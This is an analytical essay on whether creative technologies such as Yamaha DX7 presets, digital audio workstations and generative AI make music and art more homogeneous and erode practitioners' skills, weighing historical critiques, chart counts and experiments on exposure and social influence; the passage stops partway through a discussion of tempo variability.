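# Creative tools, homogenisation and the loss of skill in music and art

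## The argument and its premises

In the study of art and culture, homogenisation means that different people's works become more alike. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to work without a tool, either because practitioners' skills decay or because newcomers never acquire them. Some critics of creative technology connect the two. They argue that sophisticated tools make certain styles easier to produce, that tastes and later tools adjust to those styles, and that art ends up in a narrow range which practitioners no longer have the skill to leave. Parts of this argument are more than a century old, and critics now apply it to generative AI, meaning models that learn from a large body of existing work and produce text, images or sound on request.

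The Yamaha DX7, a digital synthesizer used in the 1980s, can make an immense number of sounds but is very hard to program. According to the music scholar Megan Lavengood (2019), in *What Makes It Sound ’80s?*, most DX7 players relied solely on the factory presets, the ready-made sounds supplied with the instrument, and so did many experienced session musicians. For example, a keyboard player recording a song that needed an electric piano in 1985 would typically have pressed the button for a preset and played her part.

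Her choice does no harm by itself. The argument is about what happens when thousands of people make the same choice, and it has five premises.

1. A tool lowers the cost of some styles more than others, counting time and effort as well as money.
2. Makers move towards the cheaper styles.
3. Audiences come to prefer what they hear and see most.
4. Toolmakers build for those preferences, so the range settles on a local optimum: a style that beats every small change from it, though a quite different style would be better still.
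5. Makers lose the unaided skills they would need to leave it.

Conclusion: art stays within a narrow range, and few practitioners are able to take it elsewhere.

The first four premises form a loop. Styles that are easy to produce become common, audiences grow to like what is common, and the next tool makes those styles even easier to produce. Skill loss would keep the loop going. If plenty of musicians could still work outside the prevailing style, a period of narrow styles would pass as other fashions do.

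### Sousa and Adorno

The American bandleader John Philip Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, attacked the phonograph and the player piano as a "substitute for human skill, intelligence, and soul". He argued that families who could hear music without practising would stop buying the cheaper instruments, their children would grow indifferent to lessons, and teachers would lose their living, until "the amateur disappears entirely" and only the machine and the professional remain. He also expected musical taste to deteriorate. He offered little evidence. He asserted that sales of the cheaper instruments were already falling, and he cited a writer in the London *Spectator* who had noticed less music-making in British homes but blamed a craze for athletics as well as the phonograph.

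Makers of records and piano rolls paid composers nothing, so Sousa had money at stake, as he admitted. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”*, places the essay in a campaign for the 1909 copyright revision and notes that Sousa's own band was a major recording ensemble. Warfield allows that Sousa's concern for amateurs may still have been sincere. But that concern doesn't depend on music becoming more alike. A family that gave up the piano for the phonograph might stop playing music yet hear many more kinds of it than before.

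Thirty-five years later the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, in *On Popular Music*, described music that had become uniform without its makers losing their skill. "The whole structure of popular music is standardized," he wrote in 1941. A chorus had thirty-two bars and a range of an octave and one note, and its harmony returned to the same fixed points whatever happened in between. He traced these standards to imitation. When one song succeeded, hundreds of others copied it, and the features that sold best became rules. Once a few large agencies controlled promotion, they excluded songs that broke the rules, and the standards became "frozen". He thought repetition won listeners over, since "one need only repeat something until it is recognized" to make them accept it. Yet he considered the arrangers of this music "probably the most competent musicians in the United States", although their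 competence did not make the music more varied.

Adorno also rejected the idea that cost explained the sameness of popular songs. He observed that songwriters still worked by hand, and that ignoring the standard patterns would not have made a song more expensive to produce. If he was right, sameness can arise without a change of tool, so a critic who finds it after a new tool arrives must still show that the tool caused it. But Adorno's own theory is hard to test. He classed many of the differences between songs and bands, and most jazz improvisation, as "pseudo-individualization", a show of variety over an identical scheme. A defender of the theory could use this category to explain away almost any variety that an opponent pointed to. To test the theory fairly, an investigator would have to fix a measure of difference beforehand.

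Homogenisation can therefore happen without deskilling, and deskilling without homogenisation. Adorno's arrangers kept their skills while the songs became more alike, and Sousa's families could lose theirs while hearing a wider range of music at home. The two problems also need different remedies. More varied presets don't help a child who never learns to play, and teaching more people the piano may not make the music they choose more varied.

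### One maker's variety and collective diversity

Suppose ten songwriters each work in a single style, and all ten styles are different. A new program then lets each of them write in three styles, but the same three for everyone. Each songwriter is now more versatile, but the number of styles in the group has fallen from ten to three. Collective diversity is the variety across works by different makers, so a songwriter who looks only at her own work cannot see it fall.

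The quality of individual works does not reveal homogenisation either. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), help from a shared AI agent improved individual pieces and reduced the effort they took, but collective diversity declined as more people adopted the agent. All the participants had the same task, so the result does not show whether their work would also converge if they chose their own. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists earlier studies with similar findings. One is Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study of short fiction, in which AI-assisted stories were individually rated as more creative but were also more similar to one another. Reports that a tool made people more creative and that it made their work more alike may therefore both be true of the same experiment.

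### The tools in question

Most of the musical evidence concerns a few studio techniques. Multitrack recording stores each instrument or voice as a separate signal, so an engineer can alter one without changing the others. In *The Studio as Compositional Tool*, the British musician and producer Brian Eno (1983) gives the example of putting an echo on only the bass drum. Players who record their parts at different times need a common pulse, which they get from a click track, a metronome played through their headphones. A sequencer is a device or program that plays programmed notes at exact times. Quantisation moves notes that a person has played onto an exact rhythmic grid.

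MIDI is the 1983 standard by which electronic instruments exchange notes as numbers, so that one maker's keyboard can control another maker's synthesizer. A book review on the website Fourmilab says that MIDI reflects a keyboard player's idea of a note, which is quite different from a violinist's or a trombonist's, and that it cannot represent some of the articulations that players of physical instruments use. In *How music will save the soul of technology*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (1996) extends the complaint to music software in general. He argues that for a player of an acoustic instrument, a note is an interpretation of what the player did, whereas in music software it becomes "a mandatory construction". MIDI is also a common example of lock-in, in which a standard persists because others use it and leaving it is difficult.

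A digital audio workstation, or DAW, is the software in which most musicians now record, edit and mix. It typically combines a multitrack recorder, a click track, a sequencer and a large stock of presets. Each of these has a default, which is what the tool does if the user changes nothing. A musician who leaves every setting at its default must still supply some notes. A generative music model needs less input, since a few words naming a genre and a mood can be enough to produce a finished recording.

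### What would count against each premise

The claim about effort would fail if a tool made every style easier in the same proportion, so that an odd sound took no more extra effort than before. Presets instead make a stock sound available at the press of a button and leave a new one as hard to make as it was. Generative tools create a similar difference in effort. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a field study of visual design that people built by describing what they wanted to an AI system, found that defaults decided whatever the builder left unspecified. A builder can accept a default without effort but has to make at least one decision to depart from it.

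Making a style easier to produce does not determine what makers will do with it. A musician who saves an hour on the piano sound may use that hour to try something strange, and once everybody has the same sound, there is a reward for avoiding it. *Sound Presets*, Yamaha's own history of the subject, describes studio professionals who regularly adjusted the factory sounds to suit the song. This is in tension with Lavengood's finding that many session players left the sounds as they were, and Yamaha has an interest in remembering the craft, though both accounts could be true of different studios. In a 2026 essay in The Brooklyn Rail, the critic Kevin Ng thinks Auto-Tune, software that corrects or distorts sung pitch, is so common in popular music that leaving it off now counts as an artistic statement. The evidence to look for is makers abandoning a style as it gets easier to produce, and there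 would have to be many of them, since a few dissenters are compatible with a general drift towards sameness.

Audiences who tire of what they hear most and look for something else would be evidence against the premise about taste. Adorno partly conceded this. He wrote that a hit needs attention to sell, but that the same attention dooms it because listeners come to know it too well. He thought the industry simply replaced the worn-out song with another on the same pattern. Whether listeners tire of single songs or of whole styles can be tested, and the premise holds only if styles wear out much more slowly than songs do.

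The premise about toolmakers joins two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. It is easy to believe that manufacturers build for existing preferences. Yamaha says that amateurs wanted exactly the sounds of their favourite artists, that a market developed for memory cartridges containing those sounds, and that later libraries were sorted into genres such as rock, pop and jazz. Ng sees a comparable drift in opera. Early studio microphones did a poor job of capturing the piercing voices that carry over a hundred-piece orchestra, so recording favoured warmer and lighter ones. The warmer sound is now the norm, even though piercing voices project more easily in an opera house. This is a critic's impression, unsupported by any count, but the change it describes has the form of a local optimum.

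The claim that the range then settles is stronger. Evidence that a range narrowed and then widened would count against it. In *The evolution of popular music*, Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) found this pattern in the American singles chart. They measured the harmony and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two instruments playing the same note equally loudly) of about 17,000 recordings from 1960 to 2010. Diversity fell to a low around 1986, then rose to a peak in the early 2000s. The chart covers what sold, not everything people made, so the finding is more direct evidence about popular taste than about musicians' range.

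When narrowing does occur, it may have a cause other than new tools. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants repeatedly picked images from a changing market and made their own modifications. When they could see how popular each image was, diversity fell and their changes became less disruptive. The experiment tested the effect of popularity information, not of a new tool, so it suggests that makers who watch one another can produce some of the sameness that critics blame on toolmakers.

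Showing skill loss requires a different kind of evidence, either from testing the same people without the tool before and after they have relied on it, or from comparing newcomers who trained with it and without it. Stable results would count against the premise, and so would finding that the skills people lost were not ones they needed to leave the style. To move beyond the factory piano, for example, a producer needs to be able to program a synthesizer or imagine a sound that is not among the presets, but she does not need to read notation.

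### The case that tools widen art

Within two months, Paul Cromelin, a vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, had replied to Sousa. Warfield quotes his claim that records would bring singing lessons from the greatest living artists to "gifted persons in remote places and of slender means". Cromelin had a commercial interest in saying so, but the idea has lasted. In October 1985 the synthesizer inventor Bob Moog, whom Lavengood quotes at length, wrote that the first synthesizers controlled by microprocessors had cost $5,000 and up, and that almost any budget would now buy a usable one. Musicians in Asheville, North Carolina, had once had to travel three hours to Charlotte to buy a synthesizer. Early in 1984 Moog watched a demonstration in an Asheville shop of an eight-voice keyboard that cost less than a plane trip to the coast. He called the change "democratization". The same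 fall in prices that gave studio professionals cheap presets also allowed people in Asheville to buy a first synthesizer.

Eno offers himself as evidence. He could neither read nor write music and played no instrument really well, and he asks how he could have been a composer "without tape and without technology". He credits the equipment with new kinds of music as well as new musicians. He says simpler machines could not have produced the sound of heavy metal, and that Jamaican reggae producers composed by removing parts from a finished recording. He grants that the studio has limits, but says earlier composers had limits too. A classical composer wrote in a notation that shaped his ideas, for an orchestra with a finite set of timbres. On this view, the limits of a new tool should be compared with those of the old one, not with complete freedom.

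The two sides can disagree even when they accept the same facts. Suppose a hundred musicians are spread evenly over ten styles. Cheap tools then raise their number to ten thousand, with 95 per cent working in one style and the remaining five hundred spread over fifty others. The number of styles has risen from ten to fifty-one, but the chance that two musicians picked at random work in different styles has dropped from about nine in ten to about one in ten. If homogenisation means a fall in how much works differ from one another, this music has become far more homogeneous, even though a listener willing to search has about five times as many styles to find.

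## How presets and software defaults make some sounds cheaper

An instrument may be able to make any sound, but players with limited time, money and training have little practical choice. Each sound requires money for equipment, hours of work to make it, and a share of the months the musician spent learning how. Homogenisation depends on how much more time and money one sound takes than another, because a musician compares the sound she can have now with the one she would have to work for.

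Suppose a keyboard player has an hour of studio time left. On an older synthesizer with knobs, an ordinary organ sound takes her ten minutes to set up and a strange sound takes twenty, so she may well spend the extra ten minutes. A newer instrument gives her the organ in one second, but programming a strange sound takes two days. The newer instrument may be able to make far more sounds than the old one, but in that hour she can use only those that somebody else has already programmed.

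Unlike the other demands of making a sound, most of the training has to be done only once. A player who has spent months learning to program sounds can make her tenth much faster than her first. Ready-made sounds should therefore influence beginners more than experts, unless the expert is in a hurry.

Researchers who study instruments call a musical pattern idiomatic if it is easier to play than the alternatives. In *Idiomatic Patterns and Aesthetic Influence in Computer Music Languages*, McPherson and Tahiroğlu (2020) apply this idea to programming languages that can in theory produce any sound, arguing that each language still makes certain structures quicker or more obvious to write. In one experiment they cite, percussionists given an unfamiliar instrument began with hand-drumming techniques, and within minutes had narrowed these to the gestures its sensors could detect. But they also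 cite a study in which musicians developed widely different styles on a very simple instrument, so ease may determine what players try first but not what they do after long practice.

### Programming the DX7

The Yamaha DX7 comes close to the imaginary instrument with the two-day sounds. It uses frequency modulation, or FM, a method that John Chowning developed at Stanford University in the 1960s. In its simplest form one sine wave, the modulator, continually alters another, the carrier:

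y(t) = A sin(2πf_c t + I sin(2πf_m t))

Here A sets the loudness, f_c and f_m are the frequencies of the carrier and the modulator, and I sets how strongly the modulator acts. The result contains the carrier frequency plus and minus whole multiples of the modulator frequency. If both are 200 hertz, the sound contains 200, 400, 600 and so on, the evenly spaced pattern of many ordinary instruments. If the modulator is raised to 280 hertz, the sound contains 80, 200, 360, 480, 760 and others, and resembles a bell. Because changing one number changes most of the frequencies, a player who wants a slightly darker trumpet can't easily guess which number to change.

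The DX7 has six sine-wave generators, or operators, and thirty-two algorithms, each a different arrangement of carriers and modulators. Every operator has an envelope, which controls how its output rises and fades after the player presses a key. Each envelope has four levels and four rates of change. With a seventh envelope for pitch, the programmer has 56 envelope values to set, in addition to the operators' frequencies. *Neural Proxies for Sound Synthesizers* (2025) used a software model of the DX7 in its experiments and describes that model as difficult to manipulate too. It adds that the choice of algorithm can change how much the other settings matter. Part of the difficulty evidently comes from FM itself, so it remains even on a modern computer screen.

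The Yamaha DX7's original display had two rows of sixteen characters. In the podcast interview *Episode 3* (Sound Expertise, 2020), Megan Lavengood explained that players could not move a slider and hear the sound change. They had to change numbers and save the result before they could listen to it. In the owner's manual, listening was step ten. Players could select a factory sound with a single press of one of thirty-two buttons, and the cartridges that came with the instrument brought the total to 128 sounds.

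The DX7's list price was $1,995. Roland's Jupiter-8, a leading analogue synthesizer, had come out two years earlier at $5,295. Dave Formula, who played keyboards for the bands Magazine and Visage, said in 1984 that he saw little difference between the DX7 and instruments costing six times as much. Lavengood puts Yamaha's sales of the DX7 at about 150,000 between 1983 and 1986. The low price put the same short list of preset sounds into many studios and garages. It did not itself favour one sound over another, but the DX7 was hard to program, which gave owners a reason to keep using the presets.

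Nobody knows exactly how many synthesizer users programmed their own sounds. The music scholar Paul Théberge reported that by the end of the 1980s marketing departments thought as few as 10 per cent did. The figure came from one model, the Prophet-5, and was based on machines that reached the factory for repair with the original presets still in memory. Musicians could not copyright their sounds at the time, so some may have erased them before a repair to keep the company from selling them. The true share could therefore have been higher.

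### One electric piano in 1986

The best evidence that musicians moved towards the sounds that were easiest to get is a count of hit records. Lavengood looked for one Yamaha DX7 preset, the electric piano E. PIANO 1, in the singles that topped the three main Billboard charts in 1986. It was on 39 per cent of the pop number ones, 40 per cent of the country ones and 61 per cent of the rhythm-and-blues ones.

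In *The Cultural Significance of Timbre Analysis*, Lavengood (2020) identifies the factory sound on a track by ear, then records the same part on her own DX7 to get a clean sample for analysis. She can do this because even professional productions typically used the factory sounds unaltered. She grants that she cannot reproduce the original player's touch and timing exactly, and she sets aside the echo, compression and equalisation that engineers added. These differences matter little for analysing a sound, but misidentifying presets is a bigger problem when counting how often they appear. The producer Jimmy Jam said in 1987 that every company now had its own version of the Fender Rhodes, the electric piano that E. PIANO 1 loosely imitates, and that he used the variations. A listener could mistake some of those for the DX7, or miss a quiet DX7 part in a dense mix. A second listener working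 independently would make the percentages more reliable.

A chart has at most fifty-two number ones a year, so each song accounts for about two percentage points or more. The count still works as a description of the year's biggest hits because it covers all of them. The musicians behind these records had budgets, producers and access to other synthesizers, so their use of a factory sound is more striking than a garage band's would have been. But it is weak evidence of how garage bands behaved.

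The count also doesn't measure how much each song depends on the preset. In Tina Turner's "What's Love Got to Do with It", E. PIANO 1 shares the accompanying chords with a guitar, while a DX7 flute adds the phrases that stand out. There is also no comparable figure for the years before the DX7. If half the number ones of the late 1970s featured a real Fender Rhodes, then the DX7 replaced one standard electric piano sound with another and may not have made the charts any more uniform.

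### What three charts can settle

Country, pop and rhythm and blues have different traditions and partly different audiences, so a sound that reaches the top of all three charts has spread beyond one genre. The count is good evidence that a ready-made sound can do this within about two and a half years. Lavengood argues that the preset made the three charts sound more alike. She quotes the music historian S. Alexander Reed, who thinks 1980s technology also drew industrial music, once avant-garde, towards mainstream pop.

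The three charts are not independent tests, however, because a song can top more than one of them, and producers and session players can work in several genres. The spread of one timbre also does not show that the songs had become alike in melody, rhythm, harmony or words. Lavengood describes the decade's music as diverse and eclectic, and treats its common "sound" as something that listeners abstract from that variety. A shared electric piano makes a country ballad and a soul ballad more alike in timbre, but each chart could remain as varied within itself as before. The overall diversity of the pop chart did reach its low point around 1986, but the timing alone does not show that the DX7 was responsible.

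The presets also made some unusual sounds easier to get. Lavengood distinguishes the sounds on 1980s hits that blend into the texture from those in what she calls the novelty layer, which players used because they stood out. The DX7 supplied both kinds. Its tubular bells are heard in Band Aid's "Do They Know It's Christmas?", and a group that wanted them no longer had to find a percussionist and a set of bells. Sounds on the preset list were easier to get than sounds off it, and many of those on the list were far from conventional. But every other owner had the same list, which made its unusual sounds less of a novelty.

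### Did the presets only follow demand?

Manufacturers have good reason to supply the sounds that customers already want, and players wanted an electric piano before Yamaha offered them one. David Briggs, a producer in Nashville, said in 1986 that everybody wanted the brass, electric piano and string sounds, and that he had not been able to improve on the factory versions he used. In MusicRadar's *Must a synth come with a large supply of good presets?*, the synthesizer maker Rob Papen says that many musicians lack the time or skill to program, and that a preset can be the starting point for a new sound or even a new song. He has a commercial interest, but his account is plausible. If Papen and Briggs are right, the 1986 count measures what people liked, and the DX7 was merely the cheapest way to get those sounds.

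This explains why the list included an electric piano, but not why so many records used this particular one. Two specialists, Dave Bristow and Gary Leuenberger, had less than four days to create all 128 presets. Every buyer then received the piano exactly as bright as they had made it. Many timbres could have met the general demand for electric pianos, but the preset narrowed that demand to one.

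Lavengood told Sound Expertise that in old issues of the American magazine Keyboard, players repeatedly said they liked the DX7 but could not get a warm sound out of it. They used it anyway, which suggests that convenience outweighed their stated preference, though her own acoustic comparison weakens that inference. The DX7 piano has clearer high overtones than the Rhodes and lacks the noise of a hammer striking metal. When Lavengood removed those features from recordings of both instruments, she expected the remaining difference to be much subtler. She suspects that part of the warmth came from feeling the hammers move under the keys, so players may have been getting roughly the sound they wanted from an instrument they enjoyed less.

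The Jupiter-8 also came with factory sounds, but it had knobs and sliders, and its owners often saved their own sounds over the factory ones. If presets simply reflected demand, we would expect Jupiter-8 owners to have kept them. The comparison is imperfect because people who paid more than $5,000 for a synthesizer were probably keener to program it than people who paid $2,000. Still, it fits the idea that presets influence players most when programming new sounds is laborious.

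Old records may offer a better test. Yamaha supplied different cartridges in different regions, and according to Lavengood, the preset PAN FLUTE came only on an American one. If supply shapes what musicians play, that sound should appear more often on American records than on British ones of the same years and styles. If musicians were only satisfying an existing taste for pan flutes, the gap should be small, because British players would have found or programmed a substitute.

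### The reaction against the presets

By 1987 some of the DX7's users were tired of it. Philip Oakey of the Human League told *Keyboard* magazine about the "DX Sound Hunt", in which the band tried all 128 sounds in search of a bell. Any sound they liked had probably appeared on fifty other records. After half an hour they would usually give up and talk of renting a PPG, a German synthesizer that cost several times as much. Yet Lavengood hears many DX7 presets on *Crash*, the group's most recent album at the time. In 1990 Roland Orzabal of Tears for Fears told other musicians to "stop using the bloody DX7 presets". In 2003 *Keyboard*'s editors recalled the DX7's electric piano as wonderfully expressive but "so overused that today it makes us cringe".

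So the popularity of an easily available sound eventually made it less valuable to the people who used it, as critics of the homogenisation argument would predict. But the reaction was slow. Michael Bolton had a number one pop single with E. PIANO 1 in January 1990, more than six years after the DX7 appeared. Musicians also didn't have to learn programming to move on from the DX7. The Korg M1, an inexpensive synthesizer from 1988 that plays back recorded sounds, later broke the DX7's sales record. A musician who replaces one manufacturer's preset piano with another's has followed fashion but is still choosing from a list of presets.

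Brian Eno did learn to program the DX7. He told an interviewer in 1988 that a fault in one of the original model's envelopes made it behave unpredictably at low settings, and that he built sounds around it. Yamaha corrected the fault in the next version, so he kept the old one. Few players had the patience for this, but his example shows that they could move beyond the presets with enough effort.

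### Grids, loops and templates

A digital audio workstation makes some arrangements easier to produce, as well as some timbres. The program displays time as a grid of bars and beats, and notes can snap to its lines. A producer who has recorded one good bar can copy it across three minutes in a few seconds, whereas playing ninety slightly different bars takes effort. A template, which is a saved project with its tracks, instruments and effects in place, lets her start the next song with the same setup as the last.

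Some of these defaults are harder to change than others. Changing the metre from four beats to seven may take one menu command, and the grid is just as helpful afterwards. Replacing a loop with a performance that develops requires someone to play it, and replacing an FM preset requires knowledge of FM. If the effort of changing a default determines its influence, the software's loops should matter more than its metre, though the critics tend to speak of the software as a single influence. Even an easily changed default can persist if the user never thinks of changing it.

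Thor Magnusson, whom McPherson and Tahiroğlu quote, argues that copying, pasting and looping make it seem normal to repeat one short performance throughout a track. He makes a similar claim about the piano keyboard, which has no keys for the pitches between its semitones. Macchiusi, in *Knowing is Seeing*, a thesis on the visual display of sound, claims that the screen spreads assumptions about music and adds visual considerations to composing. He points out that many artists have never made music without it. Both descriptions of the software are accurate, but showing that producers write differently as a result would require a comparison with similar musicians who work without the screen, and neither argument includes one.

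In a survey that Magnusson and Enrike Hurtado Mendieta published in 2007, respondents contrasted "directive" programs such as Pro Tools, Cubase and GarageBand with programming languages that seemed open-ended. Their answers are evidence of how the software feels to its users, but they do not establish that tracks made with the directive programs resemble one another more. McPherson and Tahiroğlu also doubt that the languages are as open-ended as they seem.

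Declan McGlynn writes in DJ Mag that a musician today would recognise the vast majority of features in a workstation from 2000. He attributes this to old code, the need for compatibility, and customers who expect their favourite tools to stay familiar. Producers who began work in the 2010s may therefore have used much the same layout for their entire careers, which makes its influence harder to detect because few of them can be observed before and after a change in layout.

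### Michael Terren's critique

The composer Michael Terren made the most sustained case against the workstation in his 2021 essay *The Hegemony of the DAW*. Drawing on the musicologist Robin James, he links the software to a shift in emphasis from melody and rhythm to timbre. The workstation turns qualities of sound that musicians once judged by ear into numbers they can store, repeat and automate. He also thinks it isolates people, because each project fills up with half-finished sounds and ideas filed in a way that only their owner can follow, which makes it difficult to collaborate on equal terms. Apple advertised Logic Pro 7 in 2005 with the promise of "total creative freedom", but Terren argues that only musicians who accept a model built around the keyboard have that freedom.

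Terren's evidence comes mainly from theory and his own work. In his doctoral thesis, *The grain of the digital audio workstation*, Terren (2019) reports on composing an album with techniques that bring out the software's character. A workstation as transparent as its admirers say would have no such character to bring out. In a newsletter piece, *Bleeding for the harder styles*, Terren (2021) writes that making music "has never been so lonely" and that he feels this every day. This is valuable testimony from an expert user, but working alone may suit other musicians.

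Even if Terren is right about isolation, it doesn't follow that music becomes more alike. Musicians who cannot read one another's projects might develop more distinct styles, because they would find it harder to copy each other. In the image-market experiment, variety fell when people could see what was popular, which suggests that isolation might even protect diversity. Terren's argument supports homogenisation only if the isolated producers all start from the same defaults and those defaults influence their music more than their differences in taste do. His point about timbre could also support the opposite conclusion. If producers now compete mainly on the quality of their sounds, they have more reason to avoid the factory presets than a band that competed on tunes.

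Shared sample libraries seem the most likely source of common material. A library is a collection of recorded notes, beats and phrases that a company supplies to many customers. A preset fixes only the timbre, but a recorded loop also fixes the notes, rhythm and performance, so two producers who use the same loop share far more than two who use E. PIANO 1. The case that libraries have made music more alike rests on this reasoning, though, not on a count like Lavengood's. Such a count should be easier than hers because software can search for copies of an identical recording, although it would miss some loops that producers had cut up and distorted.

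### How musicians treat what they are given

Interviews show how the effort of programming a sound affects musicians' choices. *SynthScribe* (2023) reports interviews with eight working musicians who use synthesizers. One relied on presets when a score was due soon, and the study reports that skilled players generally turn to them under time pressure. Two others used presets because the controls intimidated them. Three changed settings at random until they found something, which avoids having to learn the controls but makes the results unpredictable. Several revised their sounds after comments from collaborators, so listeners often didn't hear the preset they had first chosen. The study was looking for difficulties in order to develop better tools for finding sounds, and eight interviews are too few to establish how common any of these habits is.

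Hobbyists seem to treat presets in a similar way. *How much do you use presets?*, a poll on the music-software forum KVR Audio, drew 335 votes. Only 4 per cent said they always used presets and never touched the controls. Another 39 per cent mostly used presets and sometimes adjusted them, 32 per cent used them commonly but also built sounds from scratch, and 25 per cent used them occasionally, mainly as material to alter. The poll had no option for never using presets. People who vote in such a poll are likely to be unusually interested in synthesizers, so the share who leave everything alone is probably higher among other users. The votes suggest that most of these people combine presets with their own adjustments or sounds, which a simple count of who uses presets would miss. A small adjustment takes little effort, and it may leave a sound close to the original or make it quite different.

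Researchers have studied producers who work alone less than might be expected. Clarke (2019), in *Supporting pro-amateur composers using digital audio workstations*, notes that earlier studies usually observed skilled amateurs in collaborative settings. This gap matters because a producer working alone has nobody in the room to object to a stock sound.

Some musicians deliberately make the easy choice harder. The jazz guitarist Kurt Rosenwinkel, another of McPherson and Tahiroğlu's examples, retunes his guitar so that his hands cannot fall into their usual patterns. One of the *SynthScribe* interviewees who found synthesizers intimidating also insisted on using sounds of their own, for fear of becoming "too generic of a producer". Toolmakers can do something similar. Miller Puckette, who created the music language Pure Data, kept its building blocks basic because he wanted users to develop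 their own sound. He left out, for example, a band-limited sawtooth generator, which produces a common synthesizer wave without the overtones too high for a digital system to reproduce cleanly. His design reduces the difference in effort between stock and original sounds by making the stock sounds harder to produce, and a musician with an hour of studio time left may not want the extra work.

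## How tastes adjust to what tools produce

The count of electric pianos on the hits of 1986 shows what musicians chose to play, but not whether listeners came to want that sound. The homogenisation argument depends on whether they did. A musician who offers something other than what is easiest to make has to put in extra effort, but she also loses listeners if audiences have learned to prefer the easy option rather than merely put up with it.

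Supply might shape taste in two ways. People may grow to like a sound because they hear it often, or they may choose it because they see others choosing it. Boredom and the wish to be different work against both effects.

### Liking through repetition

People tend to like something more after seeing or hearing it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In the experiment reported in *Listen, Learn, Like!*, participants heard some melodies more often than others and preferred the ones they had heard most. They did not know that a memory test would follow, so they were probably not trying to learn the melodies.

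Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, tried the same thing with real music over about four weeks. Fifteen adults heard 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts once a day, usually while eating, driving or doing housework. A separate panel of eight musicians had rated the excerpts for complexity. The listeners rated the excerpts at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings, and their liking rose for simple and complex excerpts alike. Four of the fifteen seemed to tire slightly towards the end, almost always of the simpler music, but none of these declines was statistically significant.

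The participants heard every excerpt 28 times, so the rise could partly reflect people growing to like the task. The melody experiment avoids this problem because it compared tunes that the same people had heard different numbers of times. The fifteen participants were also keen enough on music to spend 40 minutes a day on it, and less interested listeners might have tired sooner.

A tool can make a whole style common, rather than a single piece, so another result from the same experiment is more relevant here. The best predictor of how much people liked an excerpt was how much they said they already listened to similar music. This would be expected if exposure to a style creates a taste for it. But people also seek out music they like, so the taste may have come first.

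Hearing music repeatedly doesn't always make people like it more. *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, a review of research, describes one study in which repeated hearings made people like emotionally positive music more and emotionally negative music less. In another, people came to like familiar pop more, but not a little-known classical piece. These results suggest that repetition can strengthen a reaction that listeners already have. If so, a new sound that most people dislike at first might not become much more popular, even if they hear it everywhere.

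### Boredom and the inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people most enjoy music of moderate complexity. Very simple music bores them and very complex music baffles them, so a graph of pleasure against complexity looks like an upside-down U. Repetition makes a piece easier to follow, so it seems simpler. Suppose a listener prefers a complexity of 5 out of 10, and every ten hearings make a piece seem one point simpler. A piece that starts at 7 will please her more until the twentieth hearing and less after that, while one that starts at 4 will get duller from the beginning.

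If Berlyne was right, listeners should outgrow a narrow range of simple styles and look for something harder. Madison and Schiölde designed their experiment to detect this effect and did not find it. A literature review cited in *Repetition and Aesthetic Judgment in Post-tonal Music for Large Ensemble and Orchestra* did conclude that the inverted U accounts for a large amount of data. But *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings*, a study of pictures, points out that nobody can determine where the peak lies. A researcher who can place the peak after seeing the results can fit the curve to many of them.

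Attention seems to affect how quickly people tire of music. Madison and Schiölde describe an earlier experiment in which liking kept rising for up to 32 presentations when the music played in the background, but had fallen after 32 when people listened closely. They argue that such falls occur mainly under unnatural conditions, such as when short or synthetic examples are repeated within one session. But a current hit can play several times a day, so their own schedule of one hearing a day may understate boredom.

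Musicians and producers listen closely for a living, which may be why players turned against the DX7 presets while the public was still buying records that used them. But as Adorno observed, a listener who tires of one song can replace it with another in the same style. Laboratory studies lasting a few weeks are too short to show whether listeners tire of the style itself.

### Following other people

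Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used an experimental website called Music Lab to study the effect of other people's choices, and reported their results in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then choose whether to download it.

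Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these participants among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. They could then compare how the same song fared in each of the eight worlds.

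To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ)

Here mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. If every song has the same share, G is 0. If one of the 48 songs gets every download, G is about 0.98. Inequality was higher in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. It was higher still in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Some of the extra inequality may come from people starting at the top of the page, where the most popular songs were.

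The winners were also hard to predict. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts later found similar results with a very different pool of participants. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, they reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

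Inequality rose in every world, which is good evidence that the stronger tendency was to follow the crowd, at least among people downloading songs in private. If most participants had used the counts to avoid popular songs, inequality would have fallen. People who choose music to impress their friends, or who make it for a living, have more reason to be different.

An early lead can therefore grow, and a tool that makes one style easy might give that style the lead. But Salganik and colleagues measured which songs people downloaded, not how similar the songs were. If a punk song, a ballad and a dance track took most of the downloads, popularity would be very unequal, but the popular songs would still differ in style. People may also download a popular song out of curiosity and like it no more than they would have otherwise, so the experiment shows how choices become concentrated but not whether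 tastes change too.

### Measuring the steady beat

Popular music is a long-running case in which to look for such a change. Until the late 1970s, the tempo of a hit record usually varied. Musicians slowed down at the end of a section and sped up going into a chorus or as they got excited. The Rolling Stones' "Honky Tonk Women" speeds up by 16 per cent from beginning to end. Then the click track and the sequencer made it easy to hold one tempo throughout a song.

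Carter and von Appen (2025), in *Tempo Variability in Billboard Hot 100 Songs, 1966–1995*, traced this change in 255 American hits. They took the top fifteen singles of the year for every even-numbered year from 1966 to 1994, and added 1979 and 1995. Software located the beats, and they corrected its mistakes by ear. They then calculated the tempo of every two-bar stretch and expressed the variation as a coefficient of variation, or CV:

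CV = 100 × standard deviation of the tempos / mean tempo

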